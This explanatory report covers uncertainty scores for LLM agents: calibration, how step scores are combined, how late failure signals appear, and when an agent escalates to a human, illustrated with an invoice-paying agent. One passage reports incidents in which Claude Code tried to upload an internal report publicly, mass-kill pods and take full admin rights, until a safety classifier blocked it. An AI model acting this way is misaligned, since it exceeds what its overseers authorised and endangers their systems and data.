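The office cannot work out how likely a whole run is to succeed from the step scores alone, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each correctly given a 95% chance of being right, and a single wrong step ruins it. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If errors always coincide, so that 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest at none, it is 0.95. If every run contains exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 20, it is 0.

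For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both probabilities at 0.95, the result is 0.9025 for uncorrelated errors and 0.95 for errors that always coincide.

Multiplication does work if each factor is the chance that a step is right *given that all earlier steps were right*. Similarly, the sequence probability of a text is exact because the model computes each token's probability given the tokens before it. A step score doesn't assume that the earlier steps were right, because the agent may have made a mistake that doesn't show in anything it has read since. If the accounts agent opens the wrong supplier's record, every later step is likely to concern the wrong supplier.

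Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in the household simulation ALFWorld, where a planner can compute the remaining distance to the goal. They counted a step as wrong if it increased that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual chance of making no wrong step was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low in both cases because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

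Overconfident step scores have the opposite effect and make the product too high. If the true success rate per step is 0.95 but the score is 0.99, the product over 20 independent steps is 0.82 instead of 0.36. Lin and colleagues found the same compounding in chains of four separate mathematics or trivia questions. The expected calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the product. Where they could measure a correlation between errors, the overconfidence of the single answers mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

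Both effects depend on the assumption that a wrong step cannot be repaired. An agent that notices it has the wrong supplier and searches again can still succeed. When an agent can recover this way, multiplying the step scores does not give its chance of success.

### Confidence over the course of a run

A developer can also estimate the success of the whole run directly, instead of combining step scores, and update the estimate as the agent works. Lin and colleagues propose a version of ECE for such forecasts. After every step, the agent states the probability that the run will succeed. The developer pairs each forecast with the final outcome and computes the ECE over all the pairs. Because this pools early and late forecasts, Lin and colleagues also report the average forecast minus the observed success rate at each stage, where a positive value means overconfidence.

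Two of the four models tested answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and usually finished in about three of the six steps allowed. The other two worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | Task | Successful runs | Pooled ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
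| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, and more so than at the start. The pooled figures obscure this change. For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled error is about 12 points, but the gap went from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth. An office that relied on the pooled figure would trust the forecasts too much in unusually long runs. The late figure for Gemini is less certain than the others because it comes from only 13 forecasts.

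Part of the explanation is that long runs mostly fail. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16.3 steps on the easiest task type and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 will probably fail, so if the forecast chance of success doesn't fall fast enough, it becomes increasingly overconfident.

For the same reason, the step number alone predicts surprisingly well whether a run will succeed. Lin and colleagues compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the stated forecasts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed, so the office would do better to ignore them.

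The result was different on HotpotQA, where most runs had a similar length. For Qwen2.5-32B, the stated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.591 and the step number 0.562, too close to establish a difference. For Gemini, the step number ranked runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495, and the stated forecasts did clearly better. Whether an agent's confidence adds anything to a step counter therefore depends on the task and the model.

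The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action. They were underconfident at all 50 steps, even late in the run, when their forecasts for the whole task were much too high. A company would have to check the two numbers separately.

Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence, not token probabilities, so it is still unclear how token scores drift over 50 steps. Token scores also need to be compared with the step number. A sum of negative log-probabilities grows with every token, so a score accumulated over a run could predict failure merely because failing runs are longer.

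### What recalibration can repair

Labelled data can correct poor calibration. If only 90% of past payments scored at 99% were right, the office can replace 99% with 90%. Platt scaling makes such corrections by fitting an S-shaped curve to the labelled data, and isotonic regression by fitting a step function that never decreases. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of their random splits of the data, and 200 runs did so in almost all of them.

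However, both corrections are monotone, so a payment that scores higher than another before the correction never scores lower than it afterwards. AUROC depends only on which member of each pair scores higher, so a monotone correction cannot improve it except by creating ties. If the clerk has time to check the 20 most doubtful payments a day, the correction will not change which 20 the clerk checks.

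The Llama runs in ALFWorld show that a forecast can have a very low ECE without distinguishing failing runs from successful ones. Isotonic regression reduced the pooled ECE from 0.650 to less than 0.001. It can only fit a curve that never falls, and the original forecasts were higher for failing runs, so the best fit was a flat line. The corrected forecast was about 11% at every step of every run, which was the average success rate over all steps. (This is lower than the 31.7% of runs that succeeded because failing runs have more steps.) The corrected forecast's AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing.

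Recalibration can also reduce the average calibration error while leaving forecasts at late steps wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, a single correction for all steps reduced the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence at late steps. The developer could add the step number as an input, which might improve the ranking as well, but any improvement would then come from the new information and not from correcting the old score.

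Token probabilities that cluster near 1 are another obstacle. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, nearly 98% of the smallest model's sampled answers on CommonsenseQA had a probability above 0.99, although about a third of its answers were wrong. Recalibration would give most of these answers a confidence of about 67%, unless differences like that between 0.991 and 0.9999 separated right answers from wrong ones. A trigger based on such a score would send almost all answers for review or almost none.

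Changing the training can also change which answers get low probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term to the training objective that spreads the decision token's probability evenly over the options whenever the answer is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the smallest model's ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy. The 8B model's ECE fell from 0.148 to 0.106, but its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 82.4%. Only a company that can train the model itself can use this method.

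### Errors without a sign of doubt

Some errors get the same low uncertainty as correct outputs, so no threshold can separate them. *HACK* (2025) studies models that are highly certain of a wrong answer even though they give the correct one when asked directly. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B both stated an average confidence above 0.84 in the first wrong action of a run. Only about 10% of these runs later succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

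In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing detectors find confidently wrong facts. They asked two small models factual questions in up to 30 phrasings, with different instructions and sampling settings. Some errors disappeared when the wording changed, but others persisted in every version without the model ever expressing doubt. These persistent errors made up 36% of all errors when the instructions asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", their share fell to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once in most of these cases.

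Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the few errors that remained with the invitation, compared with 34.2% of the persistent errors without it, although the results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt in words. A review trigger based on these scores may therefore work best where the agent would have admitted its doubt anyway.

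Misread instructions can be just as hard to detect. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers, and one with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. The models almost never asked. They chose one interpretation and answered it, with lower uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. The accounts agent could do the same with "pay the September invoice" if one invoice is dated September and another covers deliveries made in September.

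Questions with several valid answers can raise the uncertainty score even when the model's answer is correct. If *N* answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/*N* and the score rises to ln *N*, although any of them would be correct. Goloburda and colleagues measured how much the answers improve when a developer discards the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Sequence probability scored 0.58 on the clear questions, 0.44 when they added the ambiguous ones, and 0.42 on questions with several valid answers. They did not test reasoning models.

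An agent can also understand its task, know the facts and still do something it has no authority to do. Anthropic describes three incidents from its own use of Claude Code. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

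A separate classifier that checks each action stopped all three. Anthropic published no token scores for these incidents, so it is unknown whether an uncertainty trigger would have caught any of them. There is little reason to expect that it would, because a token probability measures how likely the model is to write a command, and a model can give a very high probability to a command that nobody authorised. Recalibration could even raise the confidence assigned to such actions if the developer labels an action as correct whenever it completes the task. The public upload would have delivered the report, and the administrator role would have given access to the billing data, so both would be labelled correct.

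## Whether the score shows failure early enough and at the right step

An error may raise the uncertainty score too late or at the wrong step. A clerk can stop a wrong payment only before the agent submits it, and can help most at the step where a short answer would correct the run. In most tests so far, scores separated failing runs from successful ones much better at the end of a run than halfway through, and the most uncertain step poorly predicted where help would be most useful.

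### Combining step scores over a run

Each step in a run gets an uncertainty score, and a developer has to combine these scores to judge the whole run. Suppose the accounts agent takes five steps with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the 0.7 is for the step where it chooses between two similar invoices. Another run has 15 routine steps that each score 0.1.

| Run score | Five steps, one doubtful | 15 routine steps |
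|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Last step | 0.2 | 0.1 |

As with tokens, the sum ranks the longer run as riskier, and the mean dilutes the doubtful choice. The maximum keeps that doubt in the score even if the agent has since opened both invoices and settled the question. The last step's score reflects what the agent has learned by then, but it misses any doubt the agent dropped without resolving.

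Oh and colleagues treat these rules as simplifications of one formula, in which a run's total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the task plus the uncertainty of each agent action and of the observation that follows it, such as a tool's result or a user's reply. Most methods leave out the observations. The agent's model can assign probabilities to a user's messages, but in a test with a simulated user, these differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

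They also tested the mean on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated user. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether a run fails:

| Model and domain | Successful runs | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
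| Kimi K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Uncertainty had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome only for GPT-4.1 in telecom. Kimi K2.5's telecom results look similar, but its 96.5% success rate on the domain's 114 tasks leaves only about four failed runs. In telecom, average uncertainty even fell more sharply late in failing runs than in successful ones.

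Some methods try to model how doubt at one step carries over to the next. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision *y*ₜ into its own part and a part that it inherits from earlier decisions:

*H*(*y*ₜ) = *H*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) + inherited uncertainty.

The inherited part is a sum of mutual information terms, each of which measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces uncertainty about the current one. If the accounts agent picks one of two suppliers with equal probability and then copies that supplier's account number with certainty, the payment step's own entropy is 0, but it inherits 0.69 from the choice of supplier.

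Calculating exact values would require exploring every possible run, so UProp samples ten runs per task, with ten alternative decisions at each step. It adds more uncertainty to a later step when the alternatives at earlier steps differ more. Across five models, this gave an average AUROC of 0.77 on tasks in a Linux operating system and 0.63 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Averaging entropy over the steps of the same samples gave 0.75 and 0.59. The improvement is small, and the sampling takes a lot of computation. UProp also needs complete runs, so it cannot be used to flag a failure before a run ends. An earlier method, SAUP, uses labelled runs to learn how much weight to give each step. According to Duan and colleagues, the labels have to come from the same kind of task.

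Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the idea that a few bad steps can ruin a run in which everything else looks normal. They score each step by the largest of four weighted signals:

- the average negative log-probability of its less predictable content words
- its similarity to the agent's own recent messages, which can reveal a loop
- the distance in meaning between a tool call and its result
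- the distance in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply

TRACER's run score combines the score of the worst step with the mean score of the worst few. If one of 20 steps scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, the plain mean is 0.14. The TRACER score is 0.7 if its two parts have equal weight and the worst few are the worst 10% of steps.

On τ²-bench, TRACER had AUROCs of 0.67–0.81 across three models and three domains, compared with 0.47–0.65 for token entropy. Three of its four signals don't use token probabilities, so much of the improvement may come from them. The token signal leaves out numbers, which would be a serious flaw in the accounts office because it would miss a doubtful digit in an account number. In all nine combinations of model and domain, taking the largest signal at each step worked better than adding the signals, but the difference was 0.03 or less in eight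 of them.

Tayebati and colleagues also present TRACER as an early warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97% of the failed retail tasks. This figure covers only failed runs. The AUROC for the same model and domain was only 0.67, which suggests many successful runs also had high scores.

### How late the signal appears

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well scores predict failure at different points in long runs. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three benchmarks that require research. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese equivalent, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many fields. The agents could search the web and read pages, and each model attempted each of 646 questions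 eight times. Runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark, and 32–50% succeeded.

To compare runs of different lengths, the AUROC was calculated at every tenth of the run, using only the information available by then and only runs with at least 11 steps. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no score had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. A real trigger would be at a further disadvantage, because the length of a run isn't known in advance.

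In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely each step was to return useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. This wording might have contributed to the weak early signal. With one model, Li, Yu and colleagues also tried two questions about the final answer, and the AUROC again stayed low until shortly before the end.

Combining signals didn't help much either. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the current confidence, raised the AUROC at the halfway point of the run from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with four token scores did no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

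The token scores were weaker even after the run had ended. Averaging their AUROCs over the 15 combinations gives:

| Token score | Mean over steps | Highest step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The mean was the worst of the three rules for every score, which supports TRACER's focus on the worst steps. Average token entropy tended to be higher in successful runs for DeepSeek-V3.2 (AUROCs of 0.27–0.38) but higher in failed runs for GLM-4.7 (AUROCs all above 0.70). If the accounts office replaced one model with the other and kept its trigger, it might start reviewing the safest runs.

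Comparing the answers from all eight attempts worked better than token scores, but in most cases it worked worse than asking the agent for its confidence at the end. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where a version of semantic entropy that counts how often each answer occurs had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 for the two models tested, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for stated confidence.

### Abandoned search directions

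Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, in which agents often give up one line of search and start another. One BrowseComp question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first looked for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then looked for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and found the right man only after combining the clues. Its confidence was lowest, at 55%, in the search that led to him, so a trigger that fired there would have interrupted the agent while it was making progress.

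They counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". The search found about three quarters of the switches that people had marked in 200 runs. By this count, 87% of BrowseComp runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. For Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3.

The correlation between confidence and the outcome was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and 0.3–0.5 five steps after it. Question difficulty alone does not explain the increase. With GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

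However, steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent may already have found an answer and be checking it, so the pattern doesn't prove that switching itself hides the signal. A comparison with coding gives the explanation some support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, stated confidence halfway through the run had AUROCs of 0.66–0.78 for three models. Only half of these runs contained a switch, perhaps because commands leave lasting changes that make it harder to start again. The accounts agent does both kinds of work, since it can abandon a mailbox search without consequences but not a payment.

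The agent's behaviour may show signs of trouble earlier than its stated confidence does. In a small test, a second model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the second model.

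### Retrying afterwards or intervening during the run

A trigger based on stated confidence would work poorly halfway through these research tasks. Flagging every run with a confidence below 80% would catch 62% of the failing runs, but only 68% of the flagged runs would be failures, compared with 62% of all runs. At the last step, the same threshold catches only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the runs it flags are failures. Raising the threshold to 90% at that step catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs are failures.

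Li, Yu and colleagues then compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ makes the agent stop and reconsider its plan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts over and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. For two models on all three benchmarks, starting over gave higher accuracy than reconsidering for a similar number of steps.

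The two methods differ in both timing and the kind of help they give, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. A fresh start might work better than a pause for reflection even if both came at the same moment. The accounts agent also could not simply retry a payment.

The accounts office should therefore ask for the agent's confidence after the agent has prepared the payment but before it submits it. The clerk would then get the late signal in time to stop the payment. In a run that sends an email at step 3, changes a supplier's record at step 8 and makes a payment at step 12, this check would come too late to stop the first two actions.

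### Foresight, difficult tasks and long runs

An early AUROC well above 0.5 may only reflect higher uncertainty scores on hard tasks, rather than a rise in the score when a run starts to go wrong. Over a whole run, the score may also just track the step number.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these explanations by changing which steps the AUROC compares. He had Qwen2.5-7B attempt 128 tasks in ALFWorld several times each, stating at every step how likely it was to succeed. Before any additional training, the results over all steps were:

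| Comparison | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Difficulty, depth and foresight together | 0.740 |
| Average confidence on one task with that on another | Difficulty | 0.884 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Depth and foresight | 0.651 |
| The same, but only at the same step number | Foresight | 0.633 |

The agent was good at recognising easy tasks but much worse at telling which attempt at a task would succeed. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.817, so confidence is better judged on the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help predict success. In those steps, confidence had an AUROC of 0.689 across all tasks and 0.606 between attempts at the same task.

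Hathidara then trained the agent to predict its own outcomes. The agent made six attempts at each training task, and every step earned a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its prediction, as in the Brier score. This reward is highest on average when the agent states the true probability of success. Four variants of the training raised the AUROC in the first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

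Almost all of this improvement came from recognising difficult tasks sooner. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585–0.661 after, and no variant improved it significantly. The estimates are imprecise because only 7–13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the comparison between attempts at the same task improved by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara interprets this as emerging foresight, but the AUROC after training was only 0.506, about the same as guessing. A control model trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.517.

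A score that identifies difficult tasks is still useful, but using it doesn't require interrupting the run. If the score shows from the start that invoices from new suppliers are hard, the office can send them to the clerk before the agent begins. A list of known suppliers might serve the same purpose without an uncertainty score.

For token-level uncertainty, the evidence is less complete. On recorded runs of the untrained model, average token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments:

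| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and length of output | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |

WebShop is a simulated online store in which the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. Token entropy carried information beyond step number and output length, with AUROCs of 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810 after their effects were removed. But each game had only one recorded run, so these data cannot show whether token entropy distinguishes good and bad attempts at the same task. Once the model had learned from the recordings, the AUROC also fell below the 0.5 expected from chance in two environments, to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, because the model had become most certain on steps of failing runs.

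### Whether help pays at the uncertain step

To find out when help pays, Li, Duan and colleagues measured its benefit at every step except the last in their 1,864 runs. They used two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. At each step, they replayed the run to that point, inserted a message and let the agent finish. The message came from one of four sources:

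- the agent's own reflection on its progress
- a critic that checked the work in a copy of the environment
- a stronger model that dictated the next action
- an adviser with notes on the agent's typical mistakes

This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. Because the recorded runs had known outcomes, the researchers could count both recoveries in failed runs and damage to successful ones.

On AppWorld, every kind of help lowered the success rate of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Help given at a randomly chosen step lowered it by an average of up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Even 14 scores combined only moderately predicted which runs to leave alone, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

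Within a failing run, the scores were much less useful. Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the steps by each uncertainty score and compared that ranking with one based on the measured benefit of help at each step. For the adviser, the most reliable source of help, P(True) matched best, but its median rank correlation was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For every score, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs, meaning that in those runs help tended to do less good at the more uncertain steps.

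The best scores for detecting failing runs differed from the best scores for finding the steps where help was most useful. P(True) was among the weakest detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it was the most consistent score for finding where to help. For both models and all four kinds of help, the most doubtful step by P(True) was the best place to help more often than a randomly chosen step. A company that chose a score by AUROC alone might therefore discard the one most useful for deciding when to ask for help.

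The mismatch may arise partly because many steps have several valid next actions, as Oh and colleagues note. If the accounts agent is unsure whether to open the mailbox or the supplier register first, the clerk's answer would not affect the result.

The first mistake is also not always the best place to intervene. In the AppWorld runs that help could save, the first step a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third of the run, but help was most useful in the middle. Help was also less effective at steps judged wrong than at steps judged correct. If the agent is about to search for the wrong supplier, a hint before the search may help more than a correction after three more steps have relied on the results.

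The best step for help also depends on who is helping. The four programs that gave help overlapped moderately in which runs they could save, but their rankings of the steps barely correlated (0.02–0.19). A clerk may therefore be most useful at different steps from any of the four programs.

### A monitor trained on measured benefit

Li, Duan and colleagues used their measurements to build a monitor that estimates the benefit of help directly. It takes the 14 scores and the step number as inputs, and they trained it on how the final result changed after each intervention. During a run, the monitor calls the adviser at the first step where the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold. It can also examine a finished run, go back to the step with the highest estimate and continue from there with the adviser's message.

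The threshold limits how many successful runs the monitor disturbs. For each successful training run, the researchers took the highest benefit that the monitor estimated at any step. With a limit of 10%, they set the threshold so that this highest estimate exceeded it in only a tenth of the runs. They tried limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one with the best results in training. The limit is not guaranteed to hold for new runs, because they refitted the monitor after setting the threshold.

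These are the success rates for AppWorld and ALFWorld and the average scores for WebShop, all in percent:

| Benchmark and model | No help | Help during the run | Help after going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
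| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain over no help was 7.8 points, and the monitor beat the best of five earlier uncertainty triggers in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Nearly half of the total gain came from the two results for Qwen on ALFWorld. Without them, the average gain was 4.9 points.

Part of the gain also came from rerunning the agent, because a rerun from the same step can end differently even without a message. With this effect subtracted, help during the run still improved Qwen's results by 15.7 points on ALFWorld but did not improve them on AppWorld.

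Limiting how many successful runs the monitor could disturb clearly mattered, since raising the limit to 100% reduced the monitor's gain in nine of the 12 comparisons. Helping once in every run, regardless of uncertainty, lowered Qwen's performance on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

Training the same monitor to predict the measured benefit of help, rather than which runs would fail, also improved results. With going back and helping, Gemma's success rate on AppWorld rose from 69.0% to 73.4% when the monitor was trained on benefit, but only to 69.3% when it was trained on failure. The gap was smaller for help during the run, where training on benefit reached 73.6% and training on failure reached 72.5%.

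Monitors that used only token probabilities fell short of the best version by an average of 2.7 points. Monitors based on P(True) were the best single-family monitors in nine of the 12 comparisons. P(True) adds only about 35 tokens per step if the software keeps the agent's context in memory. Stated confidence was a poor substitute because Gemma gave its actions a confidence of 100% at 86% of steps.

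### Help from programs and help from people

All of these measurements come from benchmarks, and the token scores come mostly from open models. Many of the tasks were much harder for the agents than processing routine invoices should be. On BrowseComp, about two thirds of the runs failed, so even a crude trigger would often have interrupted a run that needed help.

The help in these experiments also came from programs. An adviser or a stronger model can point out a mistake or suggest a better plan, but it knows little about the task that the agent couldn't find out for itself. When the clerk does know more, as with two similarly named suppliers, the agent's uncertainty could match how much asking would help much more closely than a rank correlation of 0.15 suggests.

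Training a monitor on human help in the same way would take a lot of work. Each kind of help accounted for about 20,500 of the 82,000 continuations. At one minute per answer, a clerk would need more than 340 hours to give that many answers, and the office would have to repeat at least part of the work after changing the agent.

A smaller experiment could still test whether a trigger picks useful moments to ask for help. The office could replay a few hundred past runs in a test system, asking the clerk for help at the steps the trigger selects in some runs and at random steps in the others. If help at the selected steps prevents no more payment failures than help at random steps, the score doesn't help time the requests, even if it predicts failure well.

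## How a score is turned into a decision to ask

The accounts office can set the threshold for its uncertainty score based on the costs of errors and reviews, or choose one that would have caught a chosen share of past errors. It can also train a small classifier on labelled steps or runs and use the output to decide when to ask for review.

### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a payment is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong payment loses the company an amount *L*, and a review costs *c* in the clerk's time. Suppose also that the clerk notices a share *r* of the wrong payments and never spoils a correct one. If the agent continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the company pays *c* and still loses the money on errors that the clerk misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

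*p* × *rL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*rL*).

In other words, the agent should ask when the probability of an error times the loss that a review would avert exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs €2, the clerk catches half of the errors and the company never recovers a wrong payment, the thresholds are:

| Payment | Average loss averted if it is wrong | Ask if the chance of an error exceeds |
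|---|---|---|
| €50 | €25 | 8% |
| €200 | €100 | 2% |
| €4,800 | €2,400 | 0.083% |

The clerk should review the €4,800 payment even if the agent's confidence is 99.9%, but not the €50 payment at 93%. A single threshold of a 2% chance of error would be right only for payments of about €200. The thresholds also depend on the share of errors the clerk catches. If tiredness reduced that share to one in ten, the threshold for the €50 payment would rise to 40%, because a review would be less likely to prevent an error.

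The penalty assigned to asking a question matters just as much. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can repair a failure according to its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. If the penalty is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. This threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

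*Value of Information* (2026) uses a more general rule from decision theory. The agent compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result after each possible answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In the earlier case of the supplier who never sent an invoice, *r* is 0 and asking has no value.

### Why the rule needs a calibrated probability

The cost rule multiplies *p* by an amount of money, so miscalibration in either direction is expensive. Suppose the agent estimates a 1% chance that a €200 payment is wrong when the real chance is 5%. It pays without asking, although a €2 review would have averted an expected loss of €5. If the agent instead estimates 5% when the real chance is 1%, the company spends €2 on a review that averts an expected loss of €1.

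*Act or Escalate?* proves that when the clerk catches every error and the probabilities are calibrated, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. It also proves that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the cost. If a model overstates its chance of being right by three points, a threshold of 98% works like one of 95%. The paper tested eight models and found overconfidence in 66% of the model-condition combinations.

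However, the probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If an agent should act above 80%, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. This helps with small payments but not large ones. At the threshold for the €4,800 payment, only one payment in 1,200 is wrong, so the office would need several thousand payments with similar scores to check the calibration there.

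Models do not reliably make the right choice between acting and escalating, even when the prompt states the costs. *Act or Escalate?* gave models the accuracy of a prediction and told them that an error cost four times as much as escalating. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected cost in 63.9% of cases, compared with 62.0% when the prompt did not mention costs. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1%. After fine-tuning, Qwen was right almost every time if the prompt stated the accuracy. If the prompt left it out, Qwen made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time on the two datasets tested.

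Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) compared models' requests with a rule like the one above and found that the models asked an expert even when the fee was certain to lower their score. It is safer for the office to apply the cost rule in ordinary software, outside the model.

### Setting a threshold from past errors

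If the office doesn't trust its probabilities, it can use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled past cases so that a chosen error rate holds on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. To miss at most 10% of wrong payments, the office would apply it like this:

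1. Collect past payments that turned out to be wrong, say 19 of them.
2. Compute the uncertainty score of each one.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the permitted miss rate, which gives 20 × 0.1 = 2, and take the second-lowest score as the threshold.
4. Pause the agent whenever a new payment scores at least that high.

If the next wrong payment comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 by score. The trigger misses it only if it ranks in the lowest two, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening. This guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not.

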